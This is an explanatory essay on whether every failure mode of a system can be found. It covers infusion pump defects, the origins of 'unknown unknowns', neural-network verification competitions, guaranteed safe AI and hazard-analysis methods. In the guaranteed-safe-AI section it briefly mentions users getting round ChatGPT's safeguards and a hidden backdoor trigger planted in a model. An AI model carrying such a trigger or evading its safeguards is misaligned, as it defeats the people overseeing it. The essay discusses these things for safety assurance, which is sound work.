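# Can all the unknown ways a system might fail be found, and who must know them?

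## What an unknown unknown is, and to whom it is unknown

An unknown unknown is a problem that someone has not anticipated and does not realise they have missed. Engineers took up the phrase for the surprises that appear late in the development of aircraft and weapons, and people who test software, license medical devices or work on self-driving cars now use it too. All of them try to list the ways a system can fail before it fails. People have long disputed whether any method can find everything missing from such a list. A less familiar question is who must know of a failure before it counts as found.

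### One device and its failures

An infusion pump delivers fluid, such as a painkiller, insulin or liquid food, into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A trained user types in the rate and duration, and software drives the mechanism. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same years, 14 of them in the class for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

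FDA's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) gives examples of pump problems. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others gave false alarms. Housings broke in routine use. Screens didn't make clear whether to enter data in pounds or kilograms, and a 150-pound patient entered as 150 kilograms would get a weight-based dose 2.2 times the correct size. In one case, a pump occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two, a fault called "key bounce", so a nurse who typed 10 could set a rate of 100.

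Each of these is a *failure mode*, a distinct way a system can behave that someone with standing to judge would count as a failure. Whether a behavior counts can depend on who is judging. An engineer might defend an alarm that sounds for no reason as overly cautious, but the nurse who answers it all night also has standing to judge it, and the FDA lists it among the software defects.

A failure mode is also different from a failure event, so 56,000 reports do not mean 56,000 modes. The number of failure modes a pump has depends on how finely someone divides them. FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers* grouped the most frequent problems into seven categories, including battery failure, alarm failure, over-infusion and under-infusion, and FDA (2014) listed the same seven. The list looks stable at that level of detail, but "over-infusion" includes key bounce, the pounds-for-kilograms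 mix-up and any mechanism that nobody has traced yet.

A *specification* is a stated condition that a system's behaviour must meet over a stated set of inputs. A pump's specification might require the flow to stay within five per cent of the programmed rate, for every rate from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres an hour. If key bounce makes the software register 100 instead of 10, the pump accurately delivers 100 and meets this specification, but the patient receives ten times the intended dose. A tester who searches only for violations of the specification will never report key bounce. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, whose running example is an automatic emergency brake for cars, call a discrepancy between intended and specified function a *semantic gap*. They trace it partly to surroundings too unpredictable to specify in full.

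An *unknown unknown* is a failure mode that a given party does not know about and does not know it is missing. A *known unknown* is a question that the party has asked about the system and knows it cannot yet answer. FDA's letter mentions reports in which the manufacturer could not identify the problem. In those cases the problem was a known unknown, because the manufacturer had a report of trouble and knew that it lacked an explanation.

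### Where the phrase comes from

In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew an earlier grid of this kind, the Johari window, which sorts a person's behaviour, feelings and motives by who is aware of them. Bergquist's *The New Johari Window #2* repeats Luft's definitions, in which the open field holds what both the person and others know, the blind field what only others know, the hidden field what only the person knows, and the unknown field what neither knows. Unlike the later phrase "unknown unknown", the grid specifies who does and doesn't know.

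That phrase spread through American defence procurement in the late 1960s, during an argument about money. The OSD Historical Office's history of Pentagon acquisition describes a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association by Hudson Drake, of the contractor North American Rockwell. Drake distinguished technical unknowns that a contractor was aware of and believed he could solve, whose cost he could estimate with some precision, from "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost nobody could estimate. On the Air Force's C-5A transport, for instance, ordinary steel brakes proved inadequate and the programme had to develop beryllium ones.

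In the same year Lieutenant General William Bunker used today's wording, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", and by August 1969 *Fortune* had used the short form "unk-unks" in a headline about Lockheed, the builder of the C-5A. Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, brought the term to a Senate committee in December 1971. He argued that nobody can put a price on an unknown, in testimony that Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) reproduces. Contractors had an interest in the category because a cost that nobody could have foreseen is easier to pass on to the customer.

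Most people know the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, who used it at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked whether any evidence indicated that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and added that the last tend to be the difficult ones (CNN, 2002). He was immediately asked whether this was an unknown unknown, and would not say.

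By the definitions above, the matter could not have been an unknown unknown to anyone in the room, because a reporter had just asked about it. Later in the briefing, a journalist complained that Rumsfeld had treated it as unknowable when the question was whether *he* knew of any evidence. The complaint was fair. A speaker who doesn't specify who lacks the knowledge can go from saying "I do not know" to implying that nobody could know.

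### Unconceived, overlooked and unused

The phrase "unknown unknown" covers two conditions that call for different remedies. The first is *unawareness* in the strict sense, where nobody has conceived of the possibility. A maker of medical drip regulators in 1850 could not have listed radio interference as a hazard, because the idea of a radio wave did not exist. In the second, the idea is available but the people who needed it did not apply it. Key bounce, in which electrical contacts make and break several times as they close, is probably an example, since it happens often and keypad designers routinely filter out the extra signals.

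Many overlooked failures come from combinations of familiar things. In his 2019 essay *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson accepts a reader's suggestion that unforeseen relations between things people already know about are an important subclass of unknown unknowns. His example is that researchers who test a drug on its own learn little about how it will act alongside the other drugs a patient takes.

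An exhaustive procedure can find failures like that by pairing every component with every other component, or every drug with every other drug, and having somebody look at each pair. No such procedure can find the unconceived, because the vocabulary it works through lacks the necessary term. Before a failure happens, it is hard to tell which of the two kinds it will be, and afterwards nearly every failure looks like an oversight. Smithson describes experiments from the 1970s in which people estimated how likely various political events were and later tried to recall their estimates. When an event had happened, they tended to recall a higher estimate than the one they had given. Accident investigators are presumably prone to the same error.

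Smithson's own main distinction is between what people are unaware of and what they wrongly believe they know, which he calls a false conviction. A designer who is wrongly sure that the keypad filter works has one. The philosopher Ann Kerwin lists this separately, as error, in her 1993 paper *None too solid*. A false conviction affects a search in much the same way as unawareness, since people don't look for a fault they have already ruled out.

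Kerwin's list also contains the things we do not know that we know. In engineering, the useful version of this *unknown known* is information that someone holds but does not use. It can be found by reading existing records, without a new experiment on the device. FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies* advises hospitals to go through their incident reports, event logs and pump data to work out where, when and why problems occur, because these records can hold patterns that nobody has noticed. The agency was in a similar position. It acknowledged in its white paper that it had responded to pump failures largely case by case while many of the same problems kept recurring.

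### Unknown to whom

Smithson asks anyone who talks about unknown unknowns to keep track of three roles: whoever lacks a piece of knowledge, whoever is unaware of that lack, and whoever is making the claim. One person can fill more than one role. A colleague can plausibly say that a designer is unaware of a gap in his knowledge, but it is odd for the designer to say this about himself. The claim that a failure was an unknown unknown is therefore incomplete until someone says to whom it was unknown.

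For an engineered system, the two obvious parties are the designers and the system itself. For now, saying that a pump "knows" of a failure means only that its sensors or software register the condition, so that it can sound an alarm or write a log entry. Outsiders, such as nurses, patients, hospital auditors and regulators, are a third party. The table compares all three. Most of the problems in it come from the FDA's pages, but the details of who has noticed what are illustrations.

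| | Outsiders know | Outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Designers know, pump registers it | Blocked tubing, with an alarm that nurses learn to answer | An internal fault code that only the maker's service staff can read |
| Designers know, pump does not register it | Pounds typed into a field meant for kilograms, after the maker has warned hospitals | A housing that cracked in the maker's own tests, on a pump with no sensor for cracks, before any warning goes out |
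| Designers do not know, pump registers it | A hospital pharmacist sees in the logs that one drug keeps triggering dose alerts, and does not tell the maker | The same pattern, in logs that nobody has opened |
| Designers do not know, pump does not register it | Key bounce, when a nurse has seen 100 on the screen after typing 10 and the maker has not heard of it | Key bounce before anyone noticed it |

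The example in the bottom right-hand cell has to come from the past, because anyone who could name a current one would move it into another cell by doing so. Bergquist (2022), in *The New Johari Window #30*, similarly asks how anyone knows the Johari window's unknown field exists if no one is aware of what is in it. For pumps, the recall history gives a reasonable answer. Some of the failures behind those 87 recalls must once have been in that cell, and there is no reason to think that none were left after 2009.

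The left-hand column is more encouraging. A designer's unknown unknown may be common knowledge on a hospital ward, and then a phone call is enough to inform the designer. This is one reason FDA encourages all users to report pump problems. The meaning of a *completeness claim*, a claim that every relevant case has been identified, therefore also depends on who makes it. A manufacturer who says "we know every way this pump can fail" claims much more than a regulator who says "for each way it can fail, somebody knows".

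### Three things "all" can mean

People who promise to find all the failures of a system may mean every *type* of failure, or failure mode. They may instead mean every failing *input*, which includes each setting, sequence of keystrokes or situation in which the system violates a given specification. Or they may mean enough failures that the *probability* of any other failure in use is negligible.

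An engineer can know that key bounce exists, and so know the type of failure, without knowing which key presses set it off. Finding every input that causes a failure quickly becomes a very large job. The specification above covers 9,999 rates in steps of a tenth of a millilitre. If the user can also choose among as many volumes, there are about 100 million pairs. Testing one pair a second would take a little over three years, without varying the order of the keystrokes or the state of the battery. On its page about pump software, FDA considers comprehensive system-level testing to be beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems.

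The agency is more hopeful about static analysis, in which a computer examines the program's code without running it. The computer traces all possible paths through the code, looking for particular kinds of error, such as a buffer overflow, where the software writes beyond the memory it has been given. At its best, static analysis finds every error of one kind, but it would not detect the confusing screen with the pounds and kilograms.

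Suppose a pump has a thousand undiscovered failure modes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per infusion. Together they add at most one in a million to the chance of failure per infusion. A tester could fairly call that negligible and still not know about any of the thousand modes. But the figure holds only for a particular pattern of use, and a pump that works well on a ward may be handled quite differently in a patient's home. FDA's 2010 draft guidance recommended testing specific to the intended setting for this sort of reason. Somebody also has to decide what counts as negligible. Rueß and Burton ask for an argument that an AI-based system is "sufficiently safe", and they say that this depends on the society and the risks it accepts.

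### Four positions

Much of the disagreement over unknown failures comes from people using "all" in different senses. Some people hold that once a specification and its set of inputs are fixed, search or proof can in principle settle every case. Others hold that nobody can show a list of failure modes to be complete, because people can list only the failures they have thought of. Both views can be true, because a tester might find every input that makes a pump violate its flow specification and still not know what else the specification should have mentioned.

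A statistical position is that testers can use the failures they have already found to bound the probability of the rest, without trying to name them. The fourth position is that designers should limit the harm from any failure, so that safety does not depend on a list of failures. A mechanical stop that caps the flow would protect a patient from a dangerously high rate whether the cause was key bounce, a mix-up of units or something nobody has thought of.

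## The case that every failure can be found once the specification is fixed

Once an engineer has settled on the version of a pump's software, the range of rates and the five per cent limit on flow errors, the claim "no rate in this range makes this software violate the specification" is either true or false. If it is true, the engineer can sometimes prove it. Such a proof also covers software mistakes that nobody has thought of, because it shows that no rate in the range produces the wrong flow.

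### Trying every input

The simplest proof is to test every possible input. If the flow depended only on the rate, a tester who spent one second on each of the 9,999 rates would finish in under three hours and would know which of them, if any, gave the wrong flow. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second can test them all in a little over four seconds.

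Adding a second 32-bit number makes testing every input impractical. The two numbers have 2^64 combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the same computer would need about 585 years to test them all. Real devices also have memory. A pump's response can depend on which keys the nurse pressed a minute ago, so the tester has to try sequences of inputs as well as single values.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did a similar calculation in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He worked out that testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers on every possible pair would take about 10,000 years on the machines of the day. He then made his famous remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true of the tests people can usually run, which cover a tiny fraction of the cases, but not of a function with only 9,999 possible inputs, since a tester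 could try them all in an afternoon. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about how the program works instead of looking only at what it outputs.

### When a few tests amount to a proof

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out when a small set of tests would prove a program correct. Their answer depends on the criterion a tester uses to choose test sets. A criterion is *reliable* if the test sets it permits either all pass or all fail. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one permitted test set exposes it. When a criterion has both properties, one passing test set proves the program correct, because an error would make at least one permitted set fail, and therefore all of them.

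For example, a programmer might write x² by mistake in a routine that should double a number x. Both formulas give 0 for 0 and 4 for 2. A criterion that permits only those two test values is reliable, because the routine always passes, but it isn't valid, because neither value can reveal the mistake. A criterion that permits any single number is valid, because it includes 3, for which the routine returns 9 instead of 6. It isn't reliable, because a tester might pick 2 and the routine would pass.

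Now suppose the tester has read the code and knows that the routine computes a polynomial of degree at most two. Two different polynomials of that kind agree at no more than two points, so "any three different numbers" is both reliable and valid. Passing all three tests would prove the routine correct, and x² would fail at least one. The proof depends mostly on what the tester knows about the code, since without that knowledge a tester could try every input but one and still be wrong about the last.

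### Searching for violations in learned systems

Neural networks make this sort of knowledge hard to get. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training on examples. Nobody can find a convenient fact like the degree of a polynomial just by looking at those numbers, and the network can behave oddly. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a sloth can label it a race car, with more than 99 per cent confidence, after someone changes each pixel by at most 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

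The sloth example comes from Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, which set out a research programme at the AI company DeepMind. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and they divide the work into searching efficiently for inputs that violate the specification, training networks to be consistent with it from the start, and proving that a network meets it on every input. The search, called specification testing, must be strong. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers looked robust under weak attacks but scored essentially zero under stronger ones.

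Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had already measured how much a well-aimed search can help find failures. They studied agents trained by trial and error in simulation. One kind drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester using random starting positions would need over 300,000 attempts, more than the agent made in its entire training, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

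A search program that learns from failures has little to learn from when the agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed often, to train a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

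| Agent | Random search, median attempts to find a failure | Guided search, median attempts | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, that cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues state that this gain depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. The search could easily miss a failure mode that appears only late in training. The researchers also tried a method that takes less computation, re-running every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, although the agent could still fall.

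### Bounding all the outputs at once

Formal verification avoids this problem by working with a whole set of inputs at once. The simplest technique for neural networks, *interval bound propagation*, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time.

Take a toy network with one input x, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a specification that the output y must stay above 0. The network first computes h = ReLU(2x − 1). ReLU is a standard building block that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The network then computes y = 1 − 3h. The bounds go through as follows:

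- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
- ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h lies between 0 and 0.2.
- 3h lies between 0 and 0.6, so y lies between 0.4 and 1.

So y is above 0 for every x in the range. There are infinitely many such x, and the proof took three lines.

A second network computes the same h twice, as h1 and h2, and outputs y = 0.1 + h1 − h2. The two copies cancel, so y is always 0.1 and the specification holds. But the interval method keeps only the range of each quantity and discards the fact that h1 and h2 are equal. It has to allow for h1 = 0 with h2 = 0.2, which gives −0.1, and for the reverse, which gives 0.3. The resulting bound, from −0.1 to 0.3, does not prove that the specification holds. Kohli and colleagues describe a more refined method with the same limitation as "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it cannot prove everything that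 is true.

One solution is to split the range of x. When x is 0.5 or less, h1 and h2 are both 0, so y is 0.1. If we cut the rest of the range, from 0.5 to 0.6, into three equal pieces, h1 and h2 each vary by less than 0.07 within a piece, so y cannot drop below 0.03. These four small proofs cover the whole range. Better tools track formulas as well as numbers. With the formulas, h1 and h2 both equal 2x − 1 above 0.5, so they cancel and leave y at 0.1 without further splitting.

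The difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU is in either its flat part or its sloping part, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking each one by using a single bound to rule out huge groups of combinations, but how well this works depends on the network.

That suggests changing the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be quite weak on networks in general but become tight when training takes them into account. Changing a network can also make it harder to verify. One set of test problems for verifiers includes networks that two researchers rewrote in this way without altering their behavior. A failed proof may therefore result from how a network is built rather than from what it does.

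### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reported that the main track had 24 sets and that the organisers ranked 13 tools.

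Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI programming assistant, came second, settling 3,108.

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved. One long-running set of test problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of under two minutes per problem. On a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, though some of these involved changes to only a single pixel.

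A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another set uses vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as large language models. Although the proposers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. The 138-million-parameter classifier is the largest network in the organisers' overview, but it is far smaller than a leading language model.

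Most of these properties are also narrow. A typical one requires that no small change to the pixels of a single test image alters the label. But a proof of such a property covers far more cases than anyone could test. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value may change by up to two steps in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255, one photograph has about 10^2147 variants.

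Even networks trained for provable robustness are far from meeting a specification like this everywhere. Ladner and colleagues include figures for one such network, which labelled 83.54 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.04 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct under every change of up to two steps. The tool ran out of time on 6.58 per cent, even with 1,000 seconds for each image. So for at least 10.9 per cent of images, the network's label is correct but a change of at most two steps can make it wrong. When the allowed change grows to eight steps, a network trained for that purpose labels only 57.19 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.49 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of these images correctly, so training for provable robustness lowers accuracy considerably.

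### Rice's theorem and its scope

A 1953 theorem can seem to refute this approach. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

Suppose a method could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a rate above 100. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P silently and then, if P finishes, outputs 101. The new program outputs a rate above 100 exactly when P finishes. The method could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

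Rice's theorem shows that no single method works for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems without a method that proves them all. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A device with finite memory has a finite number of states, and a computer could in principle trace them all. But even 64 bytes of memory have more than 10^150 possible states, too many to trace in practice.

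The theorem also allows for a tool that can answer "unknown" and is right whenever it answers yes or no. The interval method returns "unknown" on the second toy network, and the static analysis that FDA recommends for pump software can do the same.

The networks in the competition have a fixed size and always finish running, so the obstacle is the amount of computation verification takes. For one set of problems, the proposer turned logic puzzles into networks, so verifying each network means solving a puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every puzzle of that type. A better verifier can extend this limit, unlike the one Rice proved.

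### What a proof leaves open

A verifier takes as given a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). If any of these is wrong, a proof can be valid but about the wrong system, environment or property.

The specification is the most familiar weak point, as with the pump that accurately delivers 100 after a nurse types 10. A more recent example is a set of problems from the 2026 competition, meant partly to check that a chatbot's filter recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. Its proposers generated rewordings of such questions, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around each question's group of rewordings. The task was to determine whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere inside the box. Two tools settled all 1,080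 problems in the set, which also covers medical questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

The competition's tools can settle what happens inside the boxes, but they cannot show that the boxes are the right ones. A user may phrase the question so that it falls outside every box, where the proofs don't apply, and a counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

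Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding some specifications, such as a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which may be impossible to write. It is straightforward to require instead that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. This is sensible advice, but it moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment, which must now describe what the objects might do. For an emergency brake, Rueß and Burton similarly require proof that braking from any state in a set of known safe states keeps the car within that set. They warn that road conditions can later change in ways that nobody considered during design.

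A proof also assumes that the physical machine behaves as the verifier's model says it will. Many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while computers round them. In earlier years the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score as correct. They tightened the rules for 2026, but acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network. Rounding matters little when the margin is wide, as with the first toy network, whose output stays at least 0.4 above the limit. Accounting for rounding would still not cover hardware faults, such as a chip that overheats or a memory cell that flips.

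Verifiers are software and have bugs too. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so they usually discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026 they counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. A tool called ACT returned proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but the proposers had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal a faulty verifier. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems. The organisers eventually want every tool to supply a proof that others can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

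### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems acting in the world. Their proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a strict proof or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability of harm.

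They argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so that finding it without the key would be as hard as breaking a code. They also point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, against fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory. This comparison supports having a good theory but gives little support for requiring proof.

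The most demanding part of the definition is that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. A developer no longer has to list every way the system can fail, but has to be confident that the world model leaves out nothing relevant.

Dalrymple and colleagues soften this by asking for a model that, where feasible, errs on the side of caution by allowing for more than will actually happen. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It stops in two seconds, after 10 metres. If the model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, then nobody who starts more than 14 metres away can be hit before the car stops. The proof doesn't depend on why people step into the road, so it covers even reasons that no engineer has imagined.

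It doesn't cover a patch of ice, or a cyclist who, at 6 metres a second, could reach the car from 22 metres away. The engineer could allow for both, but Seshia and colleagues had already warned that once a model lets the surroundings do almost anything, the verifier produces so many unrealistic counterexamples that it becomes useless in practice.

Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that any guarantee about AI in the physical world would really apply to a rough approximation of that world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered critics in 2025, arguing in part that the proposal covers versions with a range of ambitions and that many of the objections apply mainly to the most ambitious ones.

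Her reply works best for systems with a narrow job. For a program that sets a pump's rate, engineers can name most of the quantities that matter and check their model against measurements. This is much harder for a general-purpose assistant that gives advice and sends messages, because its developers would need to model the people who act on what it writes. They would also need a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say is not easy to produce.

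## The case that no list of failure modes can be shown to be complete

Before engineers can write a specification for a pump, or a model of the ward around it, they have to decide what might go wrong. They usually do this through *hazard analysis*, a structured procedure for listing how a system could cause harm. Some of these procedures take a team months, but none gives the team a way to show that its list is complete.

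### How engineers build the lists

The US military set down a procedure for *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, in 1949. A team lists every part of the system, writes down the ways each part can fail, and traces how each failure would affect the rest of the system.

To build a *fault tree*, a team starts with one unwanted event, such as "the patient receives ten times the dose", and works down, asking what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. The team joins causes with "or" if any one of them is enough, and with "and" if they must occur together. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile.

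Suppose a pump prompts the nurse to confirm the rate on the screen. An overdose then requires both that the key bounces and that the nurse misses the extra zero. If the key bounces once in 1,000 entries and the nurse misses the extra zero one time in 20, this branch of the tree has a probability of one in 20,000, provided the two events are independent. A related diagram, the *event tree*, starts from an initial fault and shows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

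Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through a drawing of the plant pipe by pipe and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to quantities such as flow and pressure. For "less flow", the team asks what could reduce the flow and what would follow.

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from commands. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for accidents in which every part works as designed. The team diagrams who or what controls what. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. They then look for reasons a controller might do any of these.

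### One pump, two methods

A simple pump might have a keypad, a controller, a motor, a pressure sensor and a tube that ends in a plastic connector. When something blocks the tube, the pressure rises until the sensor trips, and the controller stops the motor and sounds an alarm. A nurse then clears the blockage and restarts the pump.

An FMEA team would go through the parts and list how each might fail. The zero key might register twice, the motor might stall, or the sensor might stick at a low reading, so that no alarm sounds when the tube is blocked. For the connector, they might write "hairline crack". Such a crack would let the drug drip onto the bed while the screen showed the right rate, and the sensor wouldn't trigger an alarm because a leak doesn't raise the pressure.

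An STPA team would ask what happens if the nurse clears the blockage at the wrong time. The motor kept pushing until the sensor tripped, so the stretched tube now holds extra drug under pressure. If the nurse opens the tube before relieving that pressure, the extra drug enters the patient all at once. The FMEA team could easily miss this because no part has failed. The STPA team could find the cracked connector by asking why a correct command might not deliver the dose, but working through a list of commands doesn't require them to inspect each connector.

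Both teams could miss a third problem. PVC, a common plastic for medical tubing, absorbs the heart drug nitroglycerin, so the patient gets less of it even though the pump delivers the right volume. An FMEA team that lists a tube's failures as "blocked", "leaking" and "disconnected" has no entry for this, and the other team, checking the commands, would find them all correct.

A HAZOP team would probably find the problem by applying the guide word "less" to the drug's concentration. But if the team had considered only flow and pressure, seven guide words would give 14 combinations, and the team could discuss them all perfectly and still miss the problem. Adding concentration makes 21, but the team could not learn from its answers to the first 14 questions that seven were missing.

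### Exhaustive over a vocabulary

A team can check every item on a list of parts, deviations or commands without showing that the list is complete. Some categories cover every possibility, since a nurse either presses "start" or doesn't. But the team will consider those two possibilities only if someone has put "press start" on the list of actions.

Adding an "everything else" category makes any list formally complete, but nobody can investigate that category as it stands. A second method may fill gaps in the first, as STPA did for the pump, but it has its own vocabulary, and the same doubt applies to the two combined. A list may happen to be complete, but on this argument a team cannot establish that by completing the procedure.

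One response is to search the gaps systematically. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, puts known objects in the rows of a table and their known properties in the columns, and suggests examining the blank cells, where people believe an object lacks a property. His small example has three objects, three properties and four blanks. Later discoveries add two objects, one property and six new links between objects and properties. Only one of these links falls in an original blank, and the other five involve a new object or property. He shows that the link in the original blank can be a clue to some of the others, but concedes that nobody can say beforehand which new objects or properties will turn up.

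Another response is to give safety teams more possible causes to consider. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, reviewed writing on more than 30 safety topics, because a classification of human error, for example, covers distraction and complacency but not faults in machinery. They compiled a checklist of possible causes that ranges from corrosion and fatigue to staff turnover and political pressure. A team that reads "distraction" on the checklist can ask whether it might cause a failure in their system, so the checklist can turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown. Leong and colleagues warn against relying on it too much and don't claim it is complete.

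### The Lewis review

The best-known dispute over completeness concerned nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from American reactors, including the chance that a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt. Its analysts picked out the relatively few accident sequences they thought mattered from an enormous number of possible ones. They studied two reactors closely and extended the results to 100.

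In 1977 the Commission appointed a panel of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered it "conceptually impossible" for fault trees and event trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They wrote that the important question is whether analysts can show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. Even then, any such calculation remains open to revision and to doubts about its completeness.

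The panel still called the method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more widely. They asked whether the analysts had missed anything *significant*, by which they meant anything that would change the overall risk by a factor of at least two. They regarded "all such analyses are incomplete by definition" as a superficial answer, since nobody claims to have analysed every possible sequence.

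In the three years since the study, people had recalculated several sequences, but nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of a major unlisted accident might have begun to appear. Some panel members concluded that the missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more, but others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

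The reassuring evidence is weaker than it looks. Three years is a short time to wait for rare events, and analysts who recalculate old sequences with the same method are likely to miss the same failures. The panel itself was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had concluded.

One reason is that a single event can disable several systems that analysts have treated as independent. If five safety systems each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all five fail together once in 10 billion. But *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how one fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems, because the builders had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. An analyst could list all five failures and still omit a fire that could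 cause them all.

Browns Ferry also shows that a list can omit things that make a system safer. Lewis and colleagues cited it as an example of people adapting during an accident, which the study's analysts could not quantify. For such reasons, the panel could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They were sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty, which the study put at a factor of five. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his panel had no reason to think the study had understated the risk itself.

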